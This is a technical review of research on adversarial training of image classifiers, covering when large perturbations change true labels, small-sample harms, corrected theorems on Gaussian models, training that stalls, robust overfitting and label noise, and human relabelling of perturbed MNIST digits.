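The gap between adversarial and ordinary training is widest at an intermediate sample size, because with very few examples ordinary training also fails to learn the signal. Clarysse and colleagues saw the gap rise and fall in the same way in simulations at this dimension. Beyond about 20,000 examples, twice the number of noise coordinates, the noise can no longer separate the training labels, and both methods find the true boundary.

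In this setting the labels are always right, and the harm disappears once there is enough data to find the true boundary. Galloway and colleagues described the reverse pattern, in which the harm grows as the learned boundary approaches the true one.

### Experiments with masks and lighting

Clarysse and colleagues looked for the same effect in images, using attacks that hide part of the object but leave it recognisable. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could place a black 2 × 2-pixel square anywhere in the 32 × 32 image. During evaluation, they tried every position, which takes about 900 predictions per image. During training, they tried only the four positions where the gradient of the loss was largest. The table gives their results for four neural networks trained on 500 images, 50 from each class.

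| Network | Training | Clean error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | ordinary | 44% | 50% | 64% |
| ResNet34 | adversarial | 52% | 40% | 66% |
| ResNet50 | ordinary | 45% | 47% | 62% |
| ResNet50 | adversarial | 53% | 45% | 68% |
| VGG11 | ordinary | 40% | 43% | 55% |
| VGG11 | adversarial | 48% | 34% | 63% |
| VGG16 | ordinary | 41% | 48% | 60% |
| VGG16 | adversarial | 50% | 42% | 65% |

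Adversarial training lowered susceptibility in every network, but clean error rose by 8 or 9 points and robust error by 2 to 8. In another test with 500 images, searching more mask positions during training raised robust error. With larger training sets, adversarial training gave the lower robust error.

Clarysse and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each method, settling on values between 0.01 and 0.03 for ordinary training but only 0.0001 for adversarial training. This is a fair way to compare the best version of each method, but part of the difference may come from the weight decay. They also used the same random subset of images for every run at a given sample size, so the repeated runs do not show how much the result depends on the choice of images.

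A second set of experiments used photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. The attacker could brighten or darken only the bird, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than ordinary training with fewer than about 200 training images, and a lower one with more. Stopping the training early reduced the gap but didn't close it. With 20 images, the robust error was 33.5% after adversarial training and 29.1% after ordinary training. Against an attack that added motion blur to the bird, adversarial training did slightly worse with 20 images and better with 50.

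The experiment closest to the theory used logistic regression to tell two hand poses apart. It used 300 training images of 200 × 200 pixels, so each image had far more pixels than there were images. Robust error rose with the size of the mask used in training. Clarysse and colleagues found more of the weight on the background around the hand after adversarial training, which matches the shift from signal to noise in the theoretical model.

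### More data against a strong attacker

More data eventually fixes the problem in the model with a directed attack, but it can make the problem worse when perturbations are large enough to reach the class averages. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ under a maximum-norm attack. It uses the linear loss, −y w·x, instead of the logistic loss to get exact formulas. The linear loss has no minimum if the weights can grow freely, so the paper keeps each weight between −W and W.

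The theorem classifies attackers by how ε compares with the entries of μ. Each entry is half the difference between the class averages in that coordinate, which also sets the zero-weight threshold for logistic regression. The constants δ₁ and δ₂ lie between 0 and 1, but the theorem does not give their values.

| Attacker | Perturbation size | Clean loss as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | below δ₁ times the smallest entry of μ | always falls |
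| Medium | above δ₂ times the largest entry, but below the smallest | falls, rises, then falls again |
| Strong | at least the largest entry | rises once the training set is large enough |

For the medium attacker, the theorem also assumes that the ratio of mean to standard deviation is the same in every coordinate. If all the entries are equal, the range of sample sizes over which more data hurts becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ.

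The result for the medium attacker depends on a doubtful step in the proof. For a single coordinate, let u be the training average of yx. Adversarial training with the linear loss maximises wu − ε|w| over |w| ≤ W. The best weight is W if u is larger than ε and −W if u is below −ε. In between, any non-zero weight gives a negative value, so the best weight is zero. The formula in the proof instead gives −W when u lies between 0 and ε, which makes the classifier predict the wrong class. If the weight is set to zero there, the clean loss falls steadily as the training set grows for every ε below μ, and the medium regime disappears.

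The strong regime still occurs under the corrected rule for any ε above μ. Take μ = 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 1.5. With two training examples, u exceeds 1.5 about 36% of the time, which gives a useful positive weight, and falls below −1.5 only 4% of the time. The chance of a positive weight drops to 16% with 16 examples and to 0.6% with 100. A small sample can make the classes look further apart than they are, and this error keeps the weight from being zero. More data corrects the error, which makes a zero weight more likely.

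Logistic regression behaves in the same way under a Euclidean attack. Suppose the class means are at distance 2 from the true boundary, in 784 dimensions with variance 1 in each. Sampling noise pushes the averages of the training classes apart, so half the distance between them is about √(4 + 784/n) instead of 2. This is the value of ε at which the best weights become zero. For ε = 2.5, it gives the following clean errors:

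| Training examples | Zero-weight threshold | Clean error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | about 14% |
| 250 | 2.7 | about 7% |
| more than about 350 | below 2.5 | 50% |

The classifier improves over the first 250 training examples, then gets much worse over the next hundred or so. The point at which more examples start to hurt depends on the ratio of dimensions to training examples. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) and Taheri and colleagues (2020) held this ratio fixed when they studied adversarially trained linear models on Gaussian data.

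Min and colleagues also tested training that minimises the number of errors directly, which does not depend on the doubtful formula. In one dimension, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the clean error rose with more data when ε was larger than 1. When ε was at most 0.5, the clean error fell from the third example on. When ε was between 0.7 and 1, it rose and then fell, so a medium regime can exist even though the proof for the linear loss does not establish it. More data already raised the test loss at ε = 0.7 for a support vector machine in two dimensions with class means at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

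In another of their models, a true-label flip does not always do harm. The inputs lie in N columns, each with one point at height μ in class +1 and one at height −μ in class −1. The classifier's boundary can have a different height in each column, and training sets it to the height closest to zero that fits the attacked examples. If the training set contains a column's upper point and ε exceeds μ, the boundary must drop below the true one at zero, to μ − ε, to keep that point's whole attack region in class +1. As long as ε is less than 2μ, the boundary stays above the lower point and the clean error remains zero. Once ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary drops below the lower point and misclassifies it. Every column in the training set then has one misclassified point, so the clean error climbs towards 50% as the data accumulate.

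### The gap between adversarial and ordinary training

An adversarially trained model can improve with more data and still fall further behind an ordinarily trained one. Chen, Min and colleagues (*More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models*, 2020) compared the clean losses of adversarial and standard training on the same Gaussian classes with the linear loss. The gap first widens and later closes if ε is smaller than every entry of μ, but it widens with each new example if ε is larger than every entry. They found the same two patterns, apart from small oscillations, when each coordinate takes only two values.

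Chen and colleagues used the same formula for the weights, but here the correction changes little. Both patterns remain, and the final gap for a large ε is half as big as they calculated. For ε close to μ, the corrected gap is widest at about

n = 2(σ/μ)² log(2/(1 − ε/μ))

where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 2μ, this is about 24 examples at ε = 0.9μ and 42 at ε = 0.99μ. Below the threshold, the price of adversarial training is therefore temporary in this model, and fairly short unless the classes overlap heavily.

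### Accurate classifiers at any perturbation size

Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In one dimension, with a mean and standard deviation of 1, he trained a linear classifier on the linear loss with ε = 20. A perturbation of that size moves almost every training example far across the decision boundary. The classifier still had a clean accuracy of 84.06%, compared with 84.12% at ε = 0 and a theoretical maximum of 84.13%.

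The zero-weight condition still holds in this experiment, but gradient descent with a fixed step size never settles at zero. With a step size of η, a negative weight rises on average by η(ε + μ) per step, and a positive weight falls by η(ε − μ). The weight rises above zero in one step and may take several to fall back. In Hayes's example with ε = 1.5μ, it rises by 2.5ημ and falls by 0.5ημ, so it is positive in five steps out of six.

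In general, the weight is positive for a fraction (ε + μ)/(2ε) of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 20μ. In one dimension, any positive weight gives the best possible classifier and any negative weight gives the worst, so the run with 84.06% accuracy must have ended on a positive weight. A run stopped at a random step would have an expected accuracy of about 52%, barely better than guessing. Hayes proves only that a positive weight is more likely than a negative one, and he notes that the advantage shrinks as ε grows.

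With 100 coordinates, the fluctuations partly cancel in the score. The classifier reached 100% accuracy at ε = 1.5μ, 2μ and 4μ. At 10μ, its accuracy averaged between 80% and 90% with the linear and logistic losses, and swung between 0% and 100% with the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. Averaged over many steps, each weight is about ημ, so the average weight vector points in the ideal direction whatever the value of ε. The movement of the weights still contains information about the classes, even though the loss is lowest when all the weights are zero.

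Hayes also treats every classifier with only positive weights as optimal, which is not quite right in more than one dimension. In the earlier example with means at (2, 1) and (−2, −1), putting nearly all the weight on the first coordinate raises the clean error from 1.3% to 2.3%.

When Hayes trained a neural network on CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm ε of 127/255 or more, its accuracy never rose above the 10% expected from guessing. Perturbations that large can turn any image almost uniformly grey. Hayes concluded that findings about adversarial training on Gaussian data may not carry over to real images, and he did not offer his own result as a defence of large perturbations. The same warning applies to the regimes of Min and colleagues.

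### Fitting wrong labels without much harm

Adversarial training with few examples and many dimensions does not always end badly. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, studied two classes with means μ and −μ where a small share η of the labels is wrong. In their setting, the number of dimensions grows faster than the square of the number of examples. The classifier then fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and keeps fitting them under attack. Its clean error after long training is nevertheless at most

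η + exp(−C₁ [(‖μ‖₂² − 4ε‖μ‖_q) / ((C₂ + ε)√d)]²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants and ‖·‖_q is the dual of the attacker's norm. The first term is unavoidable, because no classifier can predict random label errors. The second term vanishes in high dimension if ‖μ‖₂ grows faster than d^(1/4) and ε is small enough. It becomes larger as ε grows, so even here the guarantee weakens with the perturbation size.

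The theorem assumes that ε is below both the margin of the training data and a fixed constant, and that ‖μ‖₂² is much larger than ε‖μ‖_q. For a Euclidean attack, ε must therefore be a small fraction of the distance from each class mean to the true boundary, so perturbations rarely flip a true label. For norms close to the maximum norm, ε can be at most about the size of a typical entry of μ, which is also the scale of the thresholds that Min and colleagues found. The theorem therefore provides no guarantee for perturbations large enough to reach the other class.

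This result is also compatible with the harm that Clarysse and colleagues found, because the two results assume different distances between the classes. In the directed-attack model, γ grows like √(d/n), and the errors become small once (r/2)² is much larger than γ. With a fixed number of examples, r/2 must again grow faster than d^(1/4) for the errors to become small. With 1,000 dimensions and 50 examples, adversarial training at r = 12 and ε = 4 gave a robust error of 18%. Doubling both r and ε lowers that error to about 0.01%, even though the attack still covers two thirds of the distance to the true boundary.

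## From linear models to neural networks

In a linear classifier, moving an input against the weights lowers the score at a constant rate. Most of the results so far depend on this constant rate. In a neural network, the rate varies with the input, so the same calculations are reliable only for small steps.

### The first-order approximation

Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct class. Its gradient ∇p(x) points in the direction in which p rises fastest. Close to x, p behaves like a linear function, so the worst Euclidean step of size ε runs directly against the gradient and gives

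p(x + δ) ≈ p(x) − ε‖∇p(x)‖₂

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, bound the error of this approximation. If M is the largest curvature of p (its second derivative in any direction) within ε of the input, then the step lowers p by at least

ε‖∇p(x)‖₂ − Mε²/2

The second term grows with the square of ε, so the guaranteed drop is largest at ε = ‖∇p(x)‖₂/M and falls to zero at twice that value.

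A curved boundary shows what can go wrong beyond that point. Suppose class −1 lies inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin, class +1 lies outside it, and a classifier has the score f(x) = x₁² + x₂² − 1. The input (2, 0) belongs to class +1. Its score is 3, so the logistic formula gives class +1 a probability of 95%. At this input, the gradient has length 4 for the score and 0.18 for the probability. The table compares the probability of class +1 after a step of size ε towards the centre with its first-order estimate and with the probability for a flat boundary, where the score would keep falling by 4 per unit.

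| ε | First-order estimate | Flat boundary | Circular boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 73% | 78% |
| 1 | 77% | 27% | 50% |
| 2 | 59% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 41% | 0.01% | 50% |
| 4 | 23% | under 0.01% | 95% |

The estimate is already poor for a flat boundary at ε = 1, because the logistic curve gets steeper as the score approaches zero. For longer steps, it is therefore better to approximate the score than the probability. With the circle, a step can also go too far, which cannot happen with a linear classifier. A step longer than 2 passes the centre, and one longer than 3 ends back in the original class on the far side. The worst perturbation of size 4 or less stops at the centre, where the probability is 27%. One long gradient step can miss it, which is why Mądry and colleagues take many small steps.

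How far the linear picture holds depends on how the network was trained. DeepFool recalculates its linear approximation after every step, so the number of steps it needs to reach the boundary roughly measures how non-linear the network is along the way. *Adversarial Training May Be a Double-Edged Sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) reports these counts for 1,000 photographs and two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network. DeepFool needed a median of four steps and a maximum of 15 on the ordinary version, but a median of two and a maximum of four on the adversarially trained version, even though that version's boundary was about 17 times as far away. The linear picture therefore fits adversarially trained networks better, and over longer distances. However, a flat boundary can still be tilted away from the true one, so these counts don't show whether the perturbations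 changed any true labels.

### Networks that barely move from their starting weights

Theorists can say more about very wide networks whose weights hardly change during training. They call this lazy training, and such networks stay close to linear. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, studied networks with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aₛ max(0, wₛ·x)

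Each aₛ is +1 or −1 at random, each weight vector wₛ starts at random from a standard normal distribution, and every input has d coordinates and length 1. Training is lazy if every wₛ stays within C/√m of its starting point, for some constant C. Wang and colleagues proved that when training is lazy, a single gradient step on the input, of length proportional to 1/√d, flips the predicted label with high probability.

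The proof shows that the score f(x) is at most a constant, while its gradient with respect to the input has length at least √d/4. Over a step of length c/√d, the gradient changes by much less than √d, so the step can change the score by about c/4 or more. If c is large, this is enough to move the score past zero. The result covers every network in the lazy regime at once, including adversarially trained ones, and implies a robust error of at least 90% at roughly this perturbation size.

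The theorem also requires the width m to lie between d^2.4 and a constant times exp(d^0.24). For MNIST images, where d = 784, the lower limit is about 9 million units, while exp(d^0.24) is only about 140. Unless the unspecified constant exceeds 60,000, no width meets both conditions.

The predicted pattern appeared in experiments with much narrower networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units to tell 0s from 1s, using images shrunk to various sizes. All had test errors below 1%, and the step needed to flip a prediction shrank in proportion to 1/√d. They then trained networks of 1,000 units adversarially while keeping the weights close to their starting values. Robust accuracy collapsed once ε passed about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images scaled to length 1. When they let the weights move further than about 25/√m, the networks withstood perturbations of 0.2.

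These flips change the predicted label, and there is little reason to expect the true label to change too. The proof implies that the gradient keeps almost the same direction it had before training. The attack direction is therefore nearly as unrelated to the classes as it is for a linear model with random weights, which starts at about 88° from the true normal. A lazily trained network can thus be very accurate without having a well-fit boundary. Galloway and colleagues' claim does not apply to such a network, and adversarial training would usually be right to keep the old labels, but no network in the lazy regime can fit those labels.

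### Training that stalls

Networks outside the lazy regime can also fail to learn from large perturbations. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, trained a convolutional network on MNIST and a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 against maximum-norm attacks. When training started from random weights, the loss hardly fell for ε above about 0.35 on MNIST or 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Robust training on MNIST at ε = 0.4 still failed when they changed the optimiser, learning rate, batch size, attack settings or weight initialisation, or used a larger network.

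The loss fell when Shaeiri and colleagues took a network that they had already trained adversarially at a smaller ε and trained it for five more epochs at the larger one. Starting from an ordinarily trained network did not help. The tables give their results as errors, measured with a 200-step attack. In the second MNIST row, ε rose gradually from zero during training, a method that a later section examines.

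| MNIST network | Clean error | Robust error, ε = 0.3 | Robust error, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.3 | 2% | 9% | 85% |
| Raised gradually to 0.4 | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| Trained at 0.3, then at 0.4 | 2% | 6% | 10% |

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean error | Robust error, 8/255 | Robust error, 16/255 | Robust error, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 13% | 47% | 82% | 99% |
| Trained at 8/255, then at 16/255 | 25% | 44% | 68% | 90% |
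| Trained at 8/255, then at 32/255 | 67% | 72% | 76% | 84% |

The MNIST network gained robustness at ε = 0.4 without losing clean accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. At ε = 32/255, the network's robust error was 84%, only slightly better than the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes, and its clean error rose to five times the original.

To see why the starting point mattered, Shaeiri and colleagues plotted the adversarial loss along the straight line between the starting weights and the final ones. When the starting weights were random, the curve was convex for small ε, which makes the final weights easy for gradient descent to reach, but it stopped being convex as ε grew. When the starting weights came from adversarial training, the curve was close to convex even at ε = 0.4. This evidence is only suggestive, because training does not follow the straight line.

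### The largest feasible perturbation size

Training could also stall because no good classifier exists at that ε. Shaeiri and colleagues looked for the ε at which this happens by working out the best possible robust classifier for a known data distribution. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for every case, but they solved it for two simple distributions.

The first has two equally common Gaussian classes with standard deviation σ in every direction. Under a Euclidean attack, the lowest possible robust error is

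Φ((ε − D)/σ)

where D is half the distance between the class means. It reaches 50% at ε = D, the same threshold at which the best weights of a logistic regression become zero. The proof covers every classifier with a continuous boundary, so a neural network could do no better than a linear model here. In the earlier Gaussian example, with D = 2 and ε = 1.5, the formula gives the same 31% that we calculated for the perfect linear boundary. A perturbation size can therefore be feasible and still change many true labels.

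In the second distribution, every pixel is either 0 or 1, and the attack uses the maximum norm. If ε is below 0.5, rounding each pixel recovers the original image exactly, so the lowest robust error equals the lowest clean error. At ε = 0.5, the lowest robust error rises to 50%, because the attacker can turn every image the same grey.

MNIST images are nearly of this kind, so a good classifier should exist well above the ε of 0.35 at which training stalled.

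### Apparent success at an impossible size

At ε = 0.5, every MNIST image can be changed into the same grey image, so every classifier has a true robust error of about 90% on the ten digits. But Shaeiri and colleagues measured a robust error of only 20% for a network they trained at this ε, starting from one trained at ε = 0.3.

The attack had failed to find the worst perturbations. The same attack with 1,000 smaller steps raised the robust error to 70%, and 2,000 steps along the actual gradient, instead of its sign, raised it to between 80% and 86%. The network had learned a jagged loss surface on which the training attack got stuck, a problem researchers call gradient obfuscation. When Shaeiri and colleagues trained with a more precise attack, the robust error rose from 20% to 70%, and they suspected that a precise enough attack would make training at 0.5 impossible.

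Many standard checks had missed the problem. The network still appeared robust against attacks restarted from random points, 100 million random perturbations per image, and perturbations taken from another network. Passing such checks is therefore weak evidence that the network trained at 0.4 is robust, although that network also withstood the two stronger attacks.

The 10% robust error that Shaeiri and colleagues reported at 0.4 may be too low. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network at this perturbation size and measured a robust error of 8.6% with the training attack. A random search that uses no gradients raised the measured error to 19.6%.

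### Constant classifiers and unstable gradients

Liu and colleagues also studied why large perturbations make the loss hard to minimise. They first extended the zero-weight result to linear classifiers with three or more classes. For a large enough ε, the best such classifier gives every input the same answer. If the model has no bias, this is because the attacker can erase any input whose size is at most ε. The model then gives all K classes equal probability, for a loss of log K. The worst-case loss therefore can't be lower than log K, and zero weights achieve that value.

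Even below that point, adversarial loss has kinks, because the worst perturbation can change abruptly when the weights change slightly. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a single weight θ, a single input of 1 and the loss log(1 + e^θ), which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker who can move the input by ε turns the loss into

log(1 + e^(θ + ε|θ|))

At θ = 0, the slope of the loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right. With ε = 0.6, these slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so gradient descent still moves θ in the useful direction. With ε = 1.2, they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. With a fixed step size, θ then jumps back and forth across 0, as in the linear experiment with ε = 0.5.

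The theorem does not extend to neural networks, whose loss is not convex, but Liu and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In the first 2,000 updates, a larger ε produced smaller gradients, so training started slowly and the weights stayed close to their random initial values. By the end of training, the gradients had shrunk almost to zero without perturbations, but with a large ε they stayed large and changed abruptly, so the weights kept moving and converged poorly.

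Some networks became constant classifiers in another way. Most image networks use units that output zero when their input is negative. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the later layers receive no information about the image and the earlier ones receive no gradient, so training cannot recover. Adversarial training favours inactive units because a perturbation cannot affect their output. Liu and colleagues found that whole layers became inactive mostly in narrow networks at large ε.

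Their successful run at ε = 0.4 started from random weights and kept ε constant, the same approach that failed for Shaeiri and colleagues. Their run used a different network, more epochs and other training settings, and they found that the result depended heavily on the learning rate. The limit of 0.35 therefore comes from one training set-up rather than from MNIST itself.

### Optimisation or changed labels

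On MNIST at ε = 0.4, nearly all of the failure comes from optimisation. The same architecture that could not learn from random weights learned well from adversarially trained ones, with the same images and the same rule for copying labels. If changed labels had been the obstacle, starting from trained weights should have made learning harder, because perturbations computed from a better-aligned network move images towards the other true class more efficiently. Clean error stayed at 2%, so there was no sign of the damage that Galloway and colleagues predicted. At ε = 0.5, no classifier can succeed, whatever its initial weights.

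On CIFAR-10, starting from a trained network lowered the loss at 32/255, so part of the original failure was again due to optimisation. The remaining errors could come from changed labels, a network too small for the task, or the brief second round of training, which left out the usual random changes to the images. Neither group ran an experiment that separates these causes.

We cannot tell from a low robust error whether the copied labels are correct either, because a network also counts as robust if it keeps its old answer when the true label has changed. To show that the labels are wrong, people have to look at the perturbed images, as the next section discusses.

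### Robust overfitting

Label errors might do harm even if they don't prevent training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) reported in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continued adversarial training often makes networks less robust on new images. Robust test error falls until partway through training, then rises, while robust training error keeps falling. They found this robust overfitting on four image datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, under both Euclidean and maximum-norm attacks. None of the remedies they tried was much better on its own than stopping training early.

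Dong and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2021. Ordinary networks overfit badly when many training labels are wrong, because they eventually memorise the errors. Adversarial training might create such errors itself by changing images without changing their labels.

Their main experiment separated the effect of the labels from the rest of adversarial training. They perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network normally on the fixed images. With ε = 16/255, the new network clearly overfitted, but networks trained on unperturbed images or on images with Gaussian noise of size 80/255 did not. Overfitting therefore does not require an attack that changes during training, though simply perturbing images is not enough to cause it. In further runs, overfitting was weaker when they used a smaller ε or kept only images that a group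 of networks classified confidently.

They then took the probabilities that an earlier adversarially trained network gave to the perturbed images, softened them, mixed them with the original label, and used the result in place of the copied labels. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, robust error with copied labels had risen from 52.7% at the best epoch to 58.6% at the end of training. With the new labels, it rose from 51.0% to 51.2%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the rise shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 0.1.

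This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because softer labels also discourage overconfidence, whether or not the original labels were wrong. The new labels improved the best epoch by less than 2 points, so most of the benefit came from preventing a decline that early stopping also avoids.

### Mismatched labels without a true-label flip

The label noise in this account is broader than the errors Galloway and colleagues described, because Dong and colleagues treat the true label as a set of probabilities. A sharp photograph might show a cat with near certainty, while a perturbed version might show one with 90% probability. The true class is still "cat", so the true label has not flipped. But adversarial training labels the perturbed photograph "cat" with full certainty, and Dong and colleagues count the 10% difference as label noise.

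We can compare the two in the Gaussian example with class means at distance 2 from the boundary. In that example, an input at signed distance D belongs to its labelled class with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4D)).

| Signed distance before | ε | Signed distance after | Probability of the labelled class | True-label flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 99.91% to 99.86% | no |
| 1.75 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 99.9% to 73% | no |
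| 1.25 | 1.5 | −0.25 | 99.3% to 27% | yes |

Every perturbation towards the boundary creates some mismatch between the assigned label and the class probabilities, but a flip occurs only if the input crosses the boundary. Label noise in the broad sense can therefore exist at perturbation sizes far too small to cause the flips that Galloway and colleagues' argument requires. This noise may also do less harm than flips. If a thousand similar photographs are each a cat with a probability of 90% and all carry the label "cat", a network can fit them without memorising any exceptions, though it will become too confident. Mismatch acts like random label errors when perturbed images from different classes come to resemble each other but keep different labels.

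Dong and colleagues proved a lower bound on the noise for perturbations based on the true probabilities. Leaving out a term that vanishes in large training sets, the share of wrong labels is at least

(ε/2)(1 − q)κ/L − Mε²/4

Here q is the average true probability of the assigned labels, L limits how fast the probabilities can change, and κ and M are their smallest and largest curvatures near the inputs. The first term grows with ε and shrinks as the data become less ambiguous, which matches the experiments.

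However, the bound gives little information about how much noise there is. In the Gaussian example, the probability is constant parallel to the boundary, so κ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing, although the table shows plenty of mismatch. Dong and colleagues' second bound, for perturbations from a trained network, subtracts an allowance for the network's errors. This allowance is always larger than the term it is subtracted from, so the bound is never positive. The evidence for label noise in real networks therefore comes from the experiments.

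### Later tests of the explanation

Researchers have since examined the roles of wrong labels and memorisation in the account. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) added wrong labels to CIFAR-10. Networks reached their best test accuracy before they fitted the wrong labels, as the account predicts. But robust accuracy also fell late in training when no labels had been altered, so the fall does not require errors in the original dataset.

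In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that there are large networks that fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and still have a low robust error on new data. This requires good data, well-separated classes and a suitable perturbation size. The proof constructs the networks directly, so it does not show that training would find them.

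*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) confirms that overfitting on CIFAR-10 is mild at ε = 2/255 and more severe at larger ε, up to 8/255, but explains it in terms of features that several classes share rather than label noise. Overfitting that worsens with ε could therefore have a cause other than label noise. The harm that Clarysse and colleagues found with small training sets also grew with ε, even though every label in their model was correct.

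The most direct recent test comes from *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It divides the training images into a learnable set, which contains useful robust signals, and an unlearnable set, which a network can fit only by memorising. Randomly shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images made no visible difference. The network still reached almost 100% robust accuracy on those images during training, and its robust accuracy on test images declined just as it had with the correct labels.

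This is strong evidence that memorising hard images drives the late decline, but it leaves the role of changed labels unclear. The correct labels of the original images were no better than random ones. This could mean that the perturbations had already made those labels wrong, or equally that the network had no usable signal to connect the images to any label. Telling these apart would require reliable labels for the perturbed images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) still lists several other explanations, based on the stability of training, its dynamics and the complexity of what a robust network has to represent.

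## Whether common perturbation sizes change the true class of images

The argument of Galloway and colleagues applies only if perturbations are large enough to change an input's true class. We could count the inputs that crossed the true boundary in the Gaussian examples because that boundary has a formula, but there is no such formula for photographs or handwritten digits. Researchers have instead measured how far apart images of different classes lie, or asked people what they see in perturbed images. The distances suggest that the usual perturbation sizes don't change the true class, but people's answers suggest that some of them do.

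### Distances between images of different classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the maximum-norm distance from each training and test image to the nearest training image with a different label. Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes from a large collection of photographs). The table gives the smallest distance in each dataset and the ε they considered typical.

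| Dataset | ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first left out a handful of faulty images. SVHN, for example, contains one picture twice, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5.

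If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and any classifier must then get one of them wrong. If all images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest image in the dataset is robust, because a perturbation of size ε leaves an image within ε of its original and more than ε from every image with another label.

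All four datasets pass this test. Yang and colleagues also showed that neural networks can represent such a classifier. Networks trained on the test images as well as the training images reached at least 99.9% robust accuracy on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Without the test images, adversarial training reached only 43.5% on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy do not conflict in principle, and that current training methods generalise poorly.

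Their ε of 0.1 for MNIST is small compared with the 0.25 to 0.5 used in the experiments described earlier. MNIST still passes at 0.3, but its closest pair of training images fails at 0.4, and the closest CIFAR-10 pair fails at 32/255. But few images are that close. The average distance to the nearest training image with a different label is 0.99 on MNIST and 0.48 on CIFAR-10.

### Why the nearest image is a poor guide to the true boundary

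A straight line from one image to an image of another class has to cross the true boundary. The distance between the two images is therefore an upper limit on the distance from either image to the boundary, which may be much closer.

In the Gaussian example, the class means are at distance 2 from the true boundary and the variance is 1 in each of 784 dimensions. Two inputs from opposite classes are typically about 40 apart in Euclidean distance, and even the closest pair among thousands of inputs is more than 30 apart. An ε of 5 therefore passes the test easily, yet a step of that length straight towards the true boundary changes the true class of 99.9% of inputs. A classifier can be robust at ε = 5 on this sample, but it then gives the wrong answer across a wide strip beyond the true boundary.

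A comparison by Yang and colleagues points to the same problem in real images. They reassigned the labels at random and measured the distances again. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between a training image and its nearest differently labelled neighbour hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance fell from 0.212 to 0.125, so the real classes are further apart than random groups of images. But 0.125 is still twice 2ε for ε = 8/255, so CIFAR-10 would pass the test at that size even if its labels were random. MNIST would also pass at ε = 0.1. Most of the measured separation exists because the images are spread thinly over the space of possible pixel values.

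Yang and colleagues acknowledged that they measured samples, not the full distribution. They argued that images close to another class must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. That is a good reason to expect high accuracy on the test sets, but it applies less to adversarial training, which deliberately constructs images and can produce ones that would almost never occur naturally.

### Handwritten digits that people read differently

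Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, looked for perturbations that change what people see while the model's answer stays the same. They called the results invariance-based adversarial examples. For a maximum-norm limit of ε, they altered MNIST test images as follows:

1. Choose a different digit as the target, such as a 4 or a 7 for an image of a 1.
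2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of that digit, and pick the version closest to the test image.
3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version by up to ε.

The method does not use a model. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) extended the study from ε = 0.3 to ε = 0.4. One of them also altered 50 test images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. All forty agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered images, so the task was easy. The table shows how often people gave an altered image a new label.

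| ε | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

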